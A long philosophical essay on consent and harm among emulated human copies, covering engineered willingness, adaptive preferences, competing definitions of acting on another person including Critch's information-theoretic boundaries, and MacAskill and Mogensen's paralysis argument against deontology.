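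Perhaps a maker could avoid all this by creating a mind that was willing from its first moment. Bradley and Saad discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to deeply want to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows its makers gave it this wish, is delighted that they did, and believes the mission expresses its own deepest values. Bradley and Saad reply that a company couldn't simply write such values into Emma, who gets hers through long training. They also doubt that creating Sun Probe would be morally acceptable. If the mission were trivial enough, the probe would lack self-respect, and in any case it should have a chance to reflect on its values and change them. If it changed them halfway to the sun, its earlier enthusiasm would no longer justify sending it on.

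### When refusing costs too much

Leon's willingness can also change what other people agree to. Once employers can hire copies who are deleted every evening, a copy of Ruth who wants to live may find that nobody will pay enough to keep her running. She accepts deletion because she would otherwise stop running for lack of money. Her descendants live in that economy, and after many generations they may no longer mind being deleted.

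Philosophers call a preference adaptive if somebody has it because better options were out of reach. Jon Elster's model was the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have long been poor may stop wanting what they lack, so their contentment is weak evidence that they have enough. Similarly, Ruth's descendants no longer mind ending, but that doesn't show that the arrangement is good for them.

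The idea is risky, because an outsider could use it to overrule anyone with few options. A poor woman who takes a dangerous job may understand her situation well, and it wouldn't help her to declare her consent invalid and send her home without wages. But we can respect her decision and still blame an employer who shut down every safer job in town. Her consent may mean that he doesn't wrong her by hiring her, but it doesn't excuse him for closing the safer jobs.

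Leon's preference isn't adaptive in this sense, since he had a good career and could have refused. So I think he can validly consent to his own death, and so can each copy of him who still agrees in the evening. (This assumes, as before, that anyone can release others from the duty not to kill her.) The clinic chose him for his answer, but a hospital that asks a thousand people for a kidney and operates on the one who offers does the same. But the clinic can't cite his 10,000 copies as evidence that deletion is acceptable to people in general, or treat the other engineers as unreasonable for refusing.

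Consent is different when the clinic has altered the copy for its own purposes. All values have causes, but evolution isn't a person who benefits from the mother's sacrifice and then uses her willingness as an excuse. The army is a closer comparison because it does benefit from the soldier's training, but a volunteer agreed to that training before it changed him. We would think very differently of a general who raised orphans to want to die for him, even if every one of them went gladly. Consent is supposed to let a person control what others may do to her. If the clinic has fixed Copy 7's answer in advance, it has in effect given itself permission, and she no longer has that control.

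Ruth could have changed her own values on Sunday, as A could in Shulman's example. She would have agreed to the change beforehand, so there would be no start-up problem, and her copies would wake up sincerely willing. This seems better to me than relying on her signature, because each copy would consent for herself. It would be less convincing if the clinic had refused to copy her unless she made the change.

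Much depends on what the clinic does with a copy who says no. If it lets her live, or retires her at low speed, her answer makes a difference. But a clinic with a saved state of Ruth could delete the copy who refused, start another and reword the question slightly. Even if each new copy had only a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing, the clinic would on average get a yes on the 20th attempt, after killing 19 women who had said no.

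## When does an act count as acting on another person?

If the clinic deletes 19 women who said no, it plainly acts on them without their consent. Most of what copies do to each other is harder to classify. Copy 3 warms the air in the corridor, eats from the common stock and leaves a lamp on at night, and all of this affects Copy 7 in some way. Neither copy can follow a rule such as "Do not act on others without their consent" until they know what "act on" means.

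In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman uses a laser to illustrate the problem. If he fires a thousand-megawatt laser at your front door, he violates your property rights as surely as if he had used a machine gun. If nobody may use your property without your permission, you may still forbid the beam when he turns it down until it is no brighter than a torch. You may also forbid him to strike a match in his own house if you can see the flame, because some of its photons have reached your land. He would even need your permission to breathe, because some of the carbon dioxide he exhales reaches your land too.

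The Big Questions' *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015) describes a similar case, in which Arthur Firstenberg sued his neighbour for $1.43 million, claiming that radiation from her iPhone, Wi-Fi, dimmer switches and fluorescent bulbs was damaging his health. His belief had essentially no scientific basis, and the case had already lasted five years.

### Any effect, or only an intrusion?

On the broadest definition, I act on you whenever something I do affects you. This covers every indirect harm, so a woman who poisons a well a mile from your house can't excuse herself by saying she never came near you. But Friedman's match affects you too, so the rule would forbid almost everything. It would even forbid Copy 3 from asking Copy 7 for permission, because asking sends sound waves into Copy 7's ears.

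We might count only significant effects, but Friedman asks who decides which ones are significant. If you decide, you can still forbid the torch. If a judge decides by looking at the damage, we are judging rules by their consequences, which believers in absolute rights wanted to avoid. Another reply is that anyone who turns on a lamp implicitly permits the neighbours to do the same. Friedman answers that a supporter of taxes could equally claim that everyone who uses government services has implicitly agreed to pay for them.

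A narrower definition, whose best-known defender is the economist Murray Rothbard, requires a physical intrusion on someone's body or property. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard treats law as a set of prohibitions backed by violence, and thinks that many kinds of bad behaviour, such as ingratitude and most lying, don't justify violence. The definition explains why Copy 3 doesn't assault Copy 7 by refusing to speak to her. But photons cross boundaries too, and so does smoke from a house fire or a car, as *Libertarianism and Pollution* points out.

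Rothbard's answer, quoted in Consulting by RPM's *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard’s Critics Actually Read* (2015), is that crossing a boundary counts as invasion only if it also interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. Gene Callahan objected that this is hard to reconcile with the view that value is subjective. If only Firstenberg can judge how much he enjoys his house, he can insist that the dimmer switches spoil it. FEE defends Rothbard by pointing out that he had already worked out principles for the burden of proof and for distinguishing trespass from nuisance. Firstenberg would presumably have to prove that the switches were doing something to him.

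Even with this refinement, people can do terrible things without intruding. Copy 3 could starve Copy 7 by bolting her door from the outside, without entering the room or putting anything into it. It is also hard to say what would count as intruding on an emulation. If Copy 7 is a pattern of electrical charges in the clinic's computer, the clinic can delete her by touching only its own computer. To call this an intrusion, we must first decide that the pattern, or the part of the computer that runs it, is hers.

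### Worse off than when?

Perhaps I act on you only if I leave you worse off. We could then ignore the torch and still blame Copy 3 for bolting the door. But whether you are worse off can depend on which baseline we choose for the comparison.

Suppose the ten copies receive 10 units each, and Copy 3 has been giving 2 of hers to Copy 7. Today Copy 3 stops, so Copy 7 drops from 12 units to 10 and her daily output falls from 2 to 1.4. Has Copy 3 harmed Copy 7?

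- Compared with yesterday, Copy 7 has lost 2 units.
- Compared with an equal share of the stock, she has lost nothing.
- Compared with a world in which Copy 3 had never existed, she has lost 1.1 units, because nine copies would have had 11.1 each.

Under the third baseline, Copy 3 would be guilty of harm just for eating her own share. The second seems fairer, but only because we assumed that each copy is entitled to a tenth of the stock. If the stock belonged to Copy 3 alone, Copy 7 would have no share to use as a baseline.

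A more common test compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This test needs no theory of ownership, but it gives the wrong answer when someone else is waiting to do the same thing. Suppose Copies 3 and 5 both set out to smother Copy 7, and Copy 3 gets there a minute earlier. If Copy 3 had stayed in bed, Copy 7 would have lived one minute longer, so by this test Copy 3 has only shortened her life by a minute, even though Copy 3 plainly killed her.

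Some intrusions leave nobody worse off. If Copy 3 lets herself into Copy 7's room while Copy 7 is out, sleeps in the bed and leaves no trace, Copy 7 loses nothing but could reasonably object that Copy 3 should have asked.

### Rights, risks and compensation

Robert Nozick's definition fits that case better. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her, which others may not cross without her permission. He wrote, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." Nozick rejected Locke's view that nobody can permit her own killing, since she has no right to kill herself. He thought a person may let someone else do anything to her, unless she has an obligation to a third party not to allow it. For Copy 7, the third party might be Anna.

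On this definition, Copy 3 acts on Copy 7 in the relevant sense when she infringes one of Copy 7's rights. Sleeping in Copy 7's bed counts even though it does no harm, while beating her to a job doesn't count even though it may harm her a great deal. Replacing the victim doesn't change whether an act counts. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to kill someone if you immediately created a full-grown person who would be just as happy. The total happiness would be the same, but you would still have killed someone. A clinic that deletes Copy 7 and starts a fresh copy of Ruth has likewise infringed Copy 7's rights, however much the new copy benefits.

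If people may cross boundaries whenever they like, so long as they pay for it afterwards, they can keep all the gains from the exchange. Nozick calls a payment full compensation if it leaves the victim as well off as if nobody had crossed. Suppose Copy 3 would pay up to 10 units to use Copy 7's workshop for a day, and Copy 7 would accept any price above 4. If they bargain, they share a gain of 6. If Copy 3 may simply take the workshop and pay full compensation, she pays 4 and keeps the whole gain. Nozick thought it would be fairer for her to pay the price they would have agreed on, and the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate first.

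Paying afterwards makes more sense when asking first is impossible. Friedman imagines being lost and starving in the woods, breaking into a locked cabin to telephone for help, and leaving enough money to cover the damage. The owner isn't there to ask. Copy 7 lives on the same corridor as Copy 3, so asking is possible, and no payment could make up for killing her. A payment to her estate would come too late to benefit her, though Nozick noticed that she could sell the right to it while she was alive. If she faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed and the payment was 5,000 units, a company might pay her up to 5 units for that right.

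Risk also makes it difficult to forbid every boundary crossing that lacks consent. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver pointed at your head. You may knock it out of his hand. Friedman asks what you may do if the revolver has a thousand chambers, or a million. A pilot who takes off in a small plane has a tiny chance of crashing through the roof of anyone within range, and he can't ask them all for consent.

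Nozick admitted that he couldn't say how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. One idea is to set a limit on expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. But believers in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit can be no higher than the harm of losing a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, or a billion pennies, an act reaches that limit once it has a one in a billion chance of killing someone, and driving to the shops might carry that much risk.

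He considered three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to be harmless;
- allow it if the agent compensates the people it actually harms;
- allow it if the agent compensates everyone it puts at risk.

The third option seemed fairest to Nozick in principle, but it would take an enormous amount of bookkeeping. Charles Fried had proposed more simply that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks, because each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick replied that a child who dies from one of these risks has gained nothing comparable. He also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those who have to give it up. They owe the roulette player nothing, but a society that bans an epileptic from driving may owe him help with taxi fares.

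For pollution, Nozick suggested allowing an activity if its benefits outweigh its costs, and making those who benefit compensate those who suffer. Airlines might pay to soundproof the houses near an airport, for example. This may be sensible, but it gives the neighbours compensation rather than a veto, although Nozick began by requiring a person's consent before anyone could cross their boundaries.

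Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that natural rights theories, which people associate with governments that leave owners alone, look very different when applied to pollution. If owners had strict rights against every particle, they could stop each other from doing almost anything. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of smoke that falls to earth and causes a slight risk of skin irritation. If I have a strict right over my skin, nobody may light a fire without the permission of everyone it might affect. The paper finds it implausible that we have equally strong protection against every infringement. That seems right, but then we need to know how strong each protection is, and we can't work that out from the idea of a boundary. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's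 larger attempt to reconcile a minimal state with natural rights fails at every step.

This definition also depends more than the others on an account of who owns what. If acting on someone means infringing her rights, "Do not act on others without their consent" only requires us to respect whatever rights they have. Two people can both accept the rule and still disagree about whether Copy 7 owns a tenth of the food.

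### What the agent meant, and who else chose

Some people would look instead at what the agent intended or could have foreseen. This explains why we treat a shooting differently from a stumble. Suppose Copy 3 trips over a cable and cuts the power to Copy 7's computer. We wouldn't blame Copy 3 as we would if she had pulled the cable out. But she has still stopped Copy 7, and she ought to apologise and help restart her. Copy 3's lack of foresight excuses what she did, but she did act on Copy 7.

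Counting all foreseen effects is also too broad. Friedman knows that lighting his match will send photons next door, and everyone who applies for a job can foresee disappointing the other applicants. Counting only intended effects excludes these cases, but it also excludes a clinic that cuts the power to save money and regrets the effect on the women who need it. Neither test requires a theory of ownership.

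In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a second person's free, informed and deliberate act usually breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the outcome. They discuss a man who throws a lit cigarette into the bracken beside a forest. He has caused the forest fire if a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it.

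If Copy 3 gives Copy 7 an honest argument for deleting herself, and Copy 7 thinks it over and does so, Copy 3 hasn't killed her. But if Copy 3 lied about how much food was left, she has killed Copy 7, because Copy 7's choice wasn't informed. Even a free choice by the second person doesn't always relieve the first of responsibility. If the director of the clinic tells a nurse to delete Copy 7 and the nurse willingly obeys, the director has still acted on Copy 7. Hart and Honoré treated cases like this separately, as one person inducing another to act.

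Ownership also matters here, because it can affect whether a choice is free. Suppose Copy 3 tells Copy 7, "Delete yourself, or I'll stop paying for your computer." If the money is Copy 3's and she has been paying out of kindness, she is proposing to end a gift, but if part of the money is Copy 7's, she is threatening to rob Copy 7.

### A boundary made of information

Andrew Critch, who writes about AI safety, has tried to define the boundary of a living thing without mentioning property or rights. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

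- V, the "viscera", or the inside of the living thing;
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls and which serves as its actions;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls and which serves as its perceptions;
- E, the environment.

For Copy 7, V would include her thoughts, A her speech and movements, and P the signals arriving at her eyes and ears. Critch then measures how much information passes between her and the world without going through A or P:

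Infiltration = Agg Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Mut(X; Y | Z) is how much you would learn about X from Y if you already knew Z. We can measure it in bits, where one bit is the information you get from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Agg combines the results from different moments, for example by averaging them. The calculation also needs a probability for each possible history of the world. If infiltration is zero, the world affects Copy 7 only through her perceptions. If exfiltration is zero, she affects the world only through her actions.

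Suppose Copy 3 secretly tosses a coin and deletes Copy 7 if it lands heads. Nothing inside Copy 7 or in her perceptions indicates how the coin landed, but the result determines whether she is running a moment later, so this is one bit of infiltration. If Copy 3 only reads the result aloud and this upsets Copy 7, there is no infiltration, because she learned the result by hearing it.

The formula seems to separate attacking someone from talking to her, but it doesn't measure how badly one person treats another. If Copy 3 is 99% likely to delete Copy 7, infiltration is only about 0.08 bits, the same as if Copy 3 were 1% likely to do it. If Copy 3 is certain to do it, infiltration is zero, because learning about the environment can't improve a prediction that was already certain.

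Another of Critch's measures handles this better. It describes a living thing by a decision rule, which predicts its next state and actions from V, A and P alone, and measures how far those predictions are from what happens. If Copy 7's rule predicts that she will get up and go to work, her deletion makes the prediction badly wrong, however certain the deletion was. But we chose a rule that describes what she would have done without interference, so we still have the problem of choosing a baseline.

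Critch also uses the decision rule to account for something like consent. He imagines two single-celled creatures that open their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses both boundaries, but neither creature violates the other's, because each opened its membrane as its own decision rule led it to.

The formulas don't depend on who owns what. This helps with bodies, since Copy 7's skin separates her from the world whoever owns the clinic. It helps less with land. Critch gives a fence around a yard as one of his examples of a boundary, but a squatter's fence keeps people out as well as an owner's does. He suspects that respect for boundaries is more than an arbitrary preference, because very different living things could recognise a boundary and agree to respect it. He labels this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

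### Six things one copy can do to another

Suppose the copies are emulations and Copy 7 wants to keep running. Copy 3 does one of six things without her permission. The table shows whether each one counts as acting on Copy 7 under each definition. I worked out the answers myself, assuming that the part of the computer that runs Copy 7 counts as her body. "Worse off" means worse off than if Copy 3 hadn't done it. For Critch's boundary, I assume that nobody could have been certain beforehand what Copy 3 would do.

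| | Delete her | Stop paying for her upkeep | Outbid her for computing time | Pause her and save her state | Copy her | Persuade her to delete herself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any effect | yes | yes | yes | yes | not at first | yes |
| Physical intrusion | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worse off | yes | yes | yes | if she misses anything | not at first | yes, if her life was good |
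| Right infringed | yes | if Copy 3 owes her the money | no, if the sale is fair | probably | if she owns her memories | no, if Copy 3 is honest |
| Intended or foreseen effect | intended | foreseen | foreseen | intended | perhaps neither | intended |
| No free choice in between | yes | if the computer stops automatically | if the sale is automatic | yes | no effect yet | no |
| Critch's boundary | crossed inwards | crossed inwards | crossed inwards | crossed inwards | crossed outwards | not crossed |

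All seven definitions count deletion as acting on another person, so a copy who deletes another can't defend herself by pointing out that the phrase is vague. Honest persuasion is nearly the opposite case. It may end Copy 7's life, but we don't usually need someone's permission to argue with her.

The second and third acts are the hardest. Deleting Copy 7, ceasing to pay for her and outbidding her all stop her computer. Whether they differ morally depends largely on whose money it was. In *Getting the Property Problem Wrong*, Friedman thinks it is easy for libertarians to justify owning things that people made, such as trains, but hard to justify owning things that nobody made, such as land. If Ruth's wages pay for Copy 7's upkeep, the case looks easy, except that Ruth has become ten women. If a tenth of the money is Copy 7's, then Copy 3 is keeping Copy 7's money when she stops the payments,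 not withdrawing help.

Michael Huemer's moderate view of property may help here. On this view, some broad features of property are natural, while laws or conventions must settle the rest. Econlib (2014) quotes him using Friedman's laser and lamp to argue that property rights are not natural in every detail. The copies might similarly need a convention to divide Ruth's bank account, but they don't need one to know that Copy 3 may not delete Copy 7.

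Suppose, however, that Copy 3 buys all the computing time and leaves the computers idle, solely to stop Copy 7 from running. The sale was fair, so she may not have infringed any right. I think most people would still say that she used the auction to kill Copy 7. Intention therefore matters to whether she acted on Copy 7, even if it can't be the whole definition.

Pausing Copy 7 may be trivial if it lasts an hour. If it lasts 40 years, she may find that her husband is old and Anna no longer needs her. If nobody ever restarts her, the pause is as final as deletion. Her survival depends on whoever keeps the file, and they may one day delete it to free disk space.

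Copying Copy 7 doesn't change her at first, but it soon affects her. If an eleventh woman takes an equal share of the 100 units, everyone gets 9.1 instead of 10, and each copy's output falls by about a quarter, from 1.41 to 1.04. The new woman also knows Copy 7's passwords and remembers marrying her husband. But Copy 7 might object even if the clinic never ran the copy. Critch's concept of exfiltration fits this complaint quite well, because the clinic has taken all the information in her mind without her disclosing any of it.

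### If my choice settles what my copy does

Now suppose that Copies 3 and 7 are still synchronised, in identical sealed rooms, and that each is thirsty and has a glass in front of her. Both know that one glass contains water and the other poison, but neither knows which. If one drinks, so does the other. Copy 3 drinks, and the poison turns out to have been in Copy 7's glass. Has Copy 3 acted on Copy 7? I offer my own answer, drawing on Critch for one part.

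Copy 3 didn't cause Copy 7's death in the ordinary sense. If a nurse had knocked the glass out of Copy 3's hand, Copy 7 would still have drunk hers. If the clinic had instead run a cable between the rooms so that Copy 3's brain controlled Copy 7's arm, anything that stopped Copy 3 from deciding to drink would also have stopped Copy 7's arm. Copy 3 would then have poisoned another woman, perhaps without knowing it.

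While the women match perfectly, the arrangements with and without the cable look the same from outside. Critch's infiltration is zero in both, because once we know Copy 7's own state, also knowing Copy 3's state doesn't help us predict what Copy 7 will do. To tell the arrangements apart, we have to ask what would happen if somebody interfered with only one of the women.

Copy 3's choice is also evidence of Copy 7's, but that alone doesn't make it an act on Copy 7. A nurse watching Copy 3 on a camera could infer from the same evidence that Copy 7 was drinking too, without doing anything to either woman.

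The best argument that Copy 3 did act on Copy 7 comes from functional decision theory, which says she should choose as though she were settling the result of a calculation they both perform. Critch writes that an agent who reasons this way draws her boundary around everything that runs the same function and considers it all "itself". If so, Copy 3 has acted on part of herself and needs nobody's permission. Critch adds that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide which algorithms count as the same and where each one begins and ends. I would add that a boundary that is useful for making a decision may not be the boundary of a person. It is hard to explain why Copy 7 is dead and Copy 3 is no longer thirsty if they are one person.

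The link may matter less to Copy 3's decision than it seems. If she cares equally about both women and counts only what her own drinking causes, she expects half a death and half a quenched thirst. Counting both glasses doubles the expected harm and benefit, to one death and one quenched thirst. She should therefore make the same choice either way, and unless she is dying of thirst, she should not drink.

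If Copy 3 acted on Copy 7 whenever her choice settled what Copy 7 does, she would need Copy 7's permission before making any decision. She couldn't get it by asking, because in deciding to ask she would already have settled that Copy 7 would ask too. Sitting still wouldn't help, since that is also a choice they both make. It can't be wrong to act on someone without her consent if nothing a person does or refrains from doing would count as leaving her alone.

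So I don't think Copy 3 acted on Copy 7. Copy 7 picked up her own glass, knowing the same risk and for the same reasons. But if each woman's glass had been connected to a device that poisoned the woman in the other room, Copy 3 would have acted on Copy 7 in the ordinary way. She couldn't excuse herself by saying that Copy 7 was doing the same to her, because neither would have given the other permission, just as two burglars who break into each other's flats on the same night haven't.

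## If every act harms someone eventually, is every act forbidden?

Copy 3 drives to the supermarket for milk. She keeps to the speed limit and hits nobody, and nobody would expect her to ask permission for the trip. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim in *The paralysis argument* that trips like this can lead to deaths, and that in the very long run one person's acts may cause thousands or even millions of them. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die then has to explain why Copy 3 may fetch milk if she may not delete Copy 7.

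### How a trip for milk leads to deaths

Copy 3's car holds up the drivers behind her for a moment, and they hold up others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day. Each conception involves about 200 million sperm, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. Parfit argued that a child from a different conception would be a different person. So Copy 3 may cause one person to exist instead of another.

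One trip may not be enough to change a conception. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that you have probably changed one once you have altered the timing of 700,000 days in other people's lives. That figure looks too high, because they assume one child per lifetime, and a life of 80 years is about 29,000 days. On that assumption, a trip that altered one day for each of 500 people would have roughly a 1 in 60 chance of changing a conception. They add that a slight change to someone's day probably changes her later days too, which would make the chance much greater.

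The new child will probably grow up to drive. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and 3 accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so each motorist has about a 1% chance of being in a fatal one. Once the trip has put a hundred new motorists on the road in place of a hundred others, we should expect about one fatal crash that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and about one fewer of those that would have. The new motorists also hold up traffic and have children, so the changes multiply with each generation.

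Nobody can predict whom an act will eventually harm or benefit. The philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, clueless about whether any act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen think deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results, are in a worse position. Most deontologists give more weight to a harm they do than to an equal benefit, so they can't let the unknown harms and benefits cancel out, as a consequentialist might.

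### The Paralysis Argument

Southan, in *Summary*, finds six assumptions in the argument, which come to roughly this:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
3. Reasons to provide a benefit are no stronger than reasons to let someone receive it.
4. The effects of an act that we can't foresee matter far more in total than those we can.
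5. We have no reason to expect more benefit than harm among the unforeseen effects, or to expect less harm if we stay still.
6. Someone who stays still only allows what happens later.

So each of us should do as little as possible.

The first assumption, known as the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, isn't enough by itself. In a case from Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only road is so narrow that you would have to run over someone standing on it. Most people think you must stop. But driving on would actively save five people, not merely avoid allowing their deaths, so we also need the second assumption to explain why you must stop.

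For the third, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you have the only dose of a drug. You could use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly let the five be saved, so providing a benefit yourself doesn't make it count for much more.

A numerical example shows how the assumptions work together. Suppose a deontologist gives a death she causes three times the weight of a death she allows, and counts each life saved as 1, whoever saves it. If Copy 3 drives, she will cause 1,000 deaths and save 1,000 lives. If she stays in bed, a different 1,000 people will die and a different 1,000 will live, but she will only have allowed these outcomes.

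- driving: 1,000 − 3 × 1,000 = −2,000
- staying in bed: 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

Suppose driving and staying in bed each lead to b lives saved and h deaths, and deaths she causes count k times as much as deaths she doesn't cause. Driving then has a value of b − kh and staying in bed has a value of b − h, so driving is worse by (k − 1)h. Even if k were only 1.01, a thousand deaths would make driving worse by the equivalent of ten lives, which outweighs the benefit of getting the milk.

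The benefits, b, don't affect the comparison, because as far as anyone can tell, just as many will occur if Copy 3 doesn't drive, and she has no stronger reason to cause them than to let them happen. One critic has suggested that the good in people's lives may greatly exceed the bad, so that ordinary acts do enough good to make up for the harm. That would be a fair reply if staying in bed led to a future with no people in it.

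MacAskill and Mogensen also offer a simpler case, the Dice of Fortuna. Two enchanted dice lie sealed in a box, and you don't know how many sides they have. If you shake the box, you get $1. If the dice then total less than their average, someone's life is saved, and if they total the average or more, someone dies. MacAskill and Mogensen think a deontologist must refuse to shake the box, because a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for a chance of killing another. (The odds are slightly unfair. With two ordinary dice, 15 of the 36 possible rolls save a life and 21 kill. But most deontologists would probably refuse at even odds too.)

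They intend the argument to show that something in deontologists' view has to change, not that anyone should obey its conclusion. They note that in Jain ethics, the ideal death is to sit motionless until one starves, so as to harm no living thing. Most deontologists would find that absurd as a general duty. Copy 3 could not avoid harming others by sealing herself in a bomb shelter either, because she would first have to travel there and stock it.

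### Unforeseen effects, other people's choices and long chains

Lenman thought we should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how improbable an effect must be before we may disregard it. Suppose pressing a button would give you a modest benefit, but with a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to disregard. If you then learned that it would kill a million people with the same probability, you should obviously reconsider, so the threshold can't be the same for harms of every size. But if the threshold falls as the harm grows, we are again weighing harms by their probability, which is already part of the Paralysis Argument.

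Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, points out that "unforeseeable" can mean two things. Copy 3 can't foresee who will die because of her trip, but she can foresee that somebody very probably will. If she tipped a chemical into a well and knew it would one day turn poisonous, not knowing who would drink the water wouldn't excuse her. I think this is right about the well. But the chemical makes the water more dangerous, and we have no reason to think that the trip makes the future more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

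A deontologist might instead borrow Hart and Honoré's principle that other people's deliberate choices break the causal chain, in this case between the trip and the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that he will murder civilians with them and that he can buy them elsewhere if she refuses. She should refuse, which they explain by saying that selling the weapons would be doing harm, even though the dictator gives the orders. So another person's choice doesn't always break the chain, but it may still break it for Copy 3, who knows nothing about the future drivers, whereas the trader knows what her customer will do. Many crashes, though, come from lapses of attention, which aren't deliberate acts and so may not break the chain even on Hart and Honoré's view.

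The philosopher Fiona Woollard holds that someone does harm only if every link between her act and the harm is a "substantial" fact, usually a fact about what is the case rather than what isn't. A chain that runs for centuries has so many links that at least one will probably fail this test. If each link had a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that all the links in a chain of 5,000 would pass is less than 1%.

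In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an illusionist who invites you to press a button on an enormous box. The machine inside has millions of parts, and nobody knows how it works, but if you press the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you do, you kill that person. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks a long or mysterious causal chain is an excuse in itself.

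### People who wouldn't otherwise have existed

Parfit's non-identity problem starts from the same fact about conception. Suppose a government policy leaves people with foul air two centuries from now, but also changes who meets whom, so that none of those people would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say the policy made any of them worse off.

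If harming someone means making her worse off than she would have been, Copy 3 can harm only people who would have existed whether or not she drove. After enough generations, no such people will be left, so the harm she can do is limited.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this definition of harm. Unruh, for example, thinks that suffering can be a harm even if the person who suffers would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen also point out that the victims needn't be people who exist because of the trip. A driver who exists because of Copy 3 may run over a man whose conception had nothing to do with Copy 3. They expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected owes their existence to the trip. The second reply seems to me enough on its own, since even if there were at most a few dozen deaths, they would outweigh the benefit of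 the milk.

The clinic might try a similar excuse with Copy 7, that she wouldn't exist if it hadn't made her. This might answer a complaint about how it made her, but not one about deleting her, because without the deletion she would still have existed and would have been alive the next day.

### Is staying in bed a way of doing harm?

Staying still doesn't always count as merely allowing harm. Jonathan Bennett imagined an earthquake that throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, it seems wrong to say you only let her die.

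On Bennett's theory, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about you that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Staying motionless rules out nearly all of them. If Copy 3 spends Tuesday motionless in bed, the future that follows will depend on her having done exactly that, so she will have made that future happen too. Both of her options would then involve doing harm, and the argument would give her no reason to prefer bed.

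MacAskill and Mogensen reply that she might make the whole future happen without making any single event in it happen. Suppose staying in bed leads to events 1, 2 and 3, while each of her three alternatives leads to a different two of them. Each event would have happened under most of her alternatives, but the combination wouldn't have happened under any. The logic is correct, but the reply fits badly with the traffic mechanism. If a few milliseconds can change who comes to exist, most people born 500 years from now would have existed under hardly any of her alternatives.

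Their other reply is that many philosophers reject Bennett's theory. In one of Bennett's own cases, Henry is in a sealed room where dust will settle, close an electric circuit and blow up Bill unless Henry moves. If Henry lies still, daydreaming, most people would say that he lets Bill die. In Warren Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people if he keeps still. Henry seems free to keep still and save them, although we don't usually let people kill one to save five.

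MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain the argument supports staying still. If it doesn't, they suspect it supports something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan. Unruh accepts the assumption about staying still for a different reason. If everything we do counts as doing harm, we should presumably choose whatever does the least, and that might take over our lives just as completely. I think the objection that the argument may not support staying still weakens it more than MacAskill and Mogensen allow, but Unruh is right that this objection doesn't give deontologists what they want.

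### What the agent is aiming at

Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, credits David O'Brien with suggesting that deontologists could use the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine treats harms we intend, or use as a means, as harder to justify than harms we merely foresee. If the special constraint covers only intended harms, Copy 3, who is only trying to get milk, may drive to the shop.

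This permits the trip, but it would also permit the driver on his way to the five drowning people to run over the person in the road, since he doesn't intend to kill that person. Most deontologists want to say that he must stop. Chappell also notes that in 2014 Howard Nye made an argument very similar to MacAskill and Mogensen's, and argued against this reply by comparing small harms that we use as a means with larger ones that we cause as a side effect.

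Chappell suspects that our belief in constraints simply depends on how noticeable the victim is. We object strongly when someone harms a person we can see, and hardly at all when the victim is an unknown stranger in the far future. If this is right, the constraint against killing Copy 7 is also in doubt, because she may seem to matter more than the strangers only because she lives down the corridor.

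MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a way out that also depends on the agent's aim. In the argument, a pint of milk is weighed against an enormous number of unforeseen harms, but someone working to prevent a catastrophic pandemic is aiming at benefits that may be just as enormous. MacAskill and Mogensen quote Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk to humanity's future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. In the sum above, an act that adds B lives' worth of benefit is better than staying in bed if B exceeds (k − 1)h.

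So Copy 3 could fetch milk to keep up her strength for that work, but not because she likes it in her tea. As they put it, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." They accept how demanding this is because they think consequentialism demands the same. But deontologists who accepted it could no longer make their common objection that consequentialism asks too much of people.

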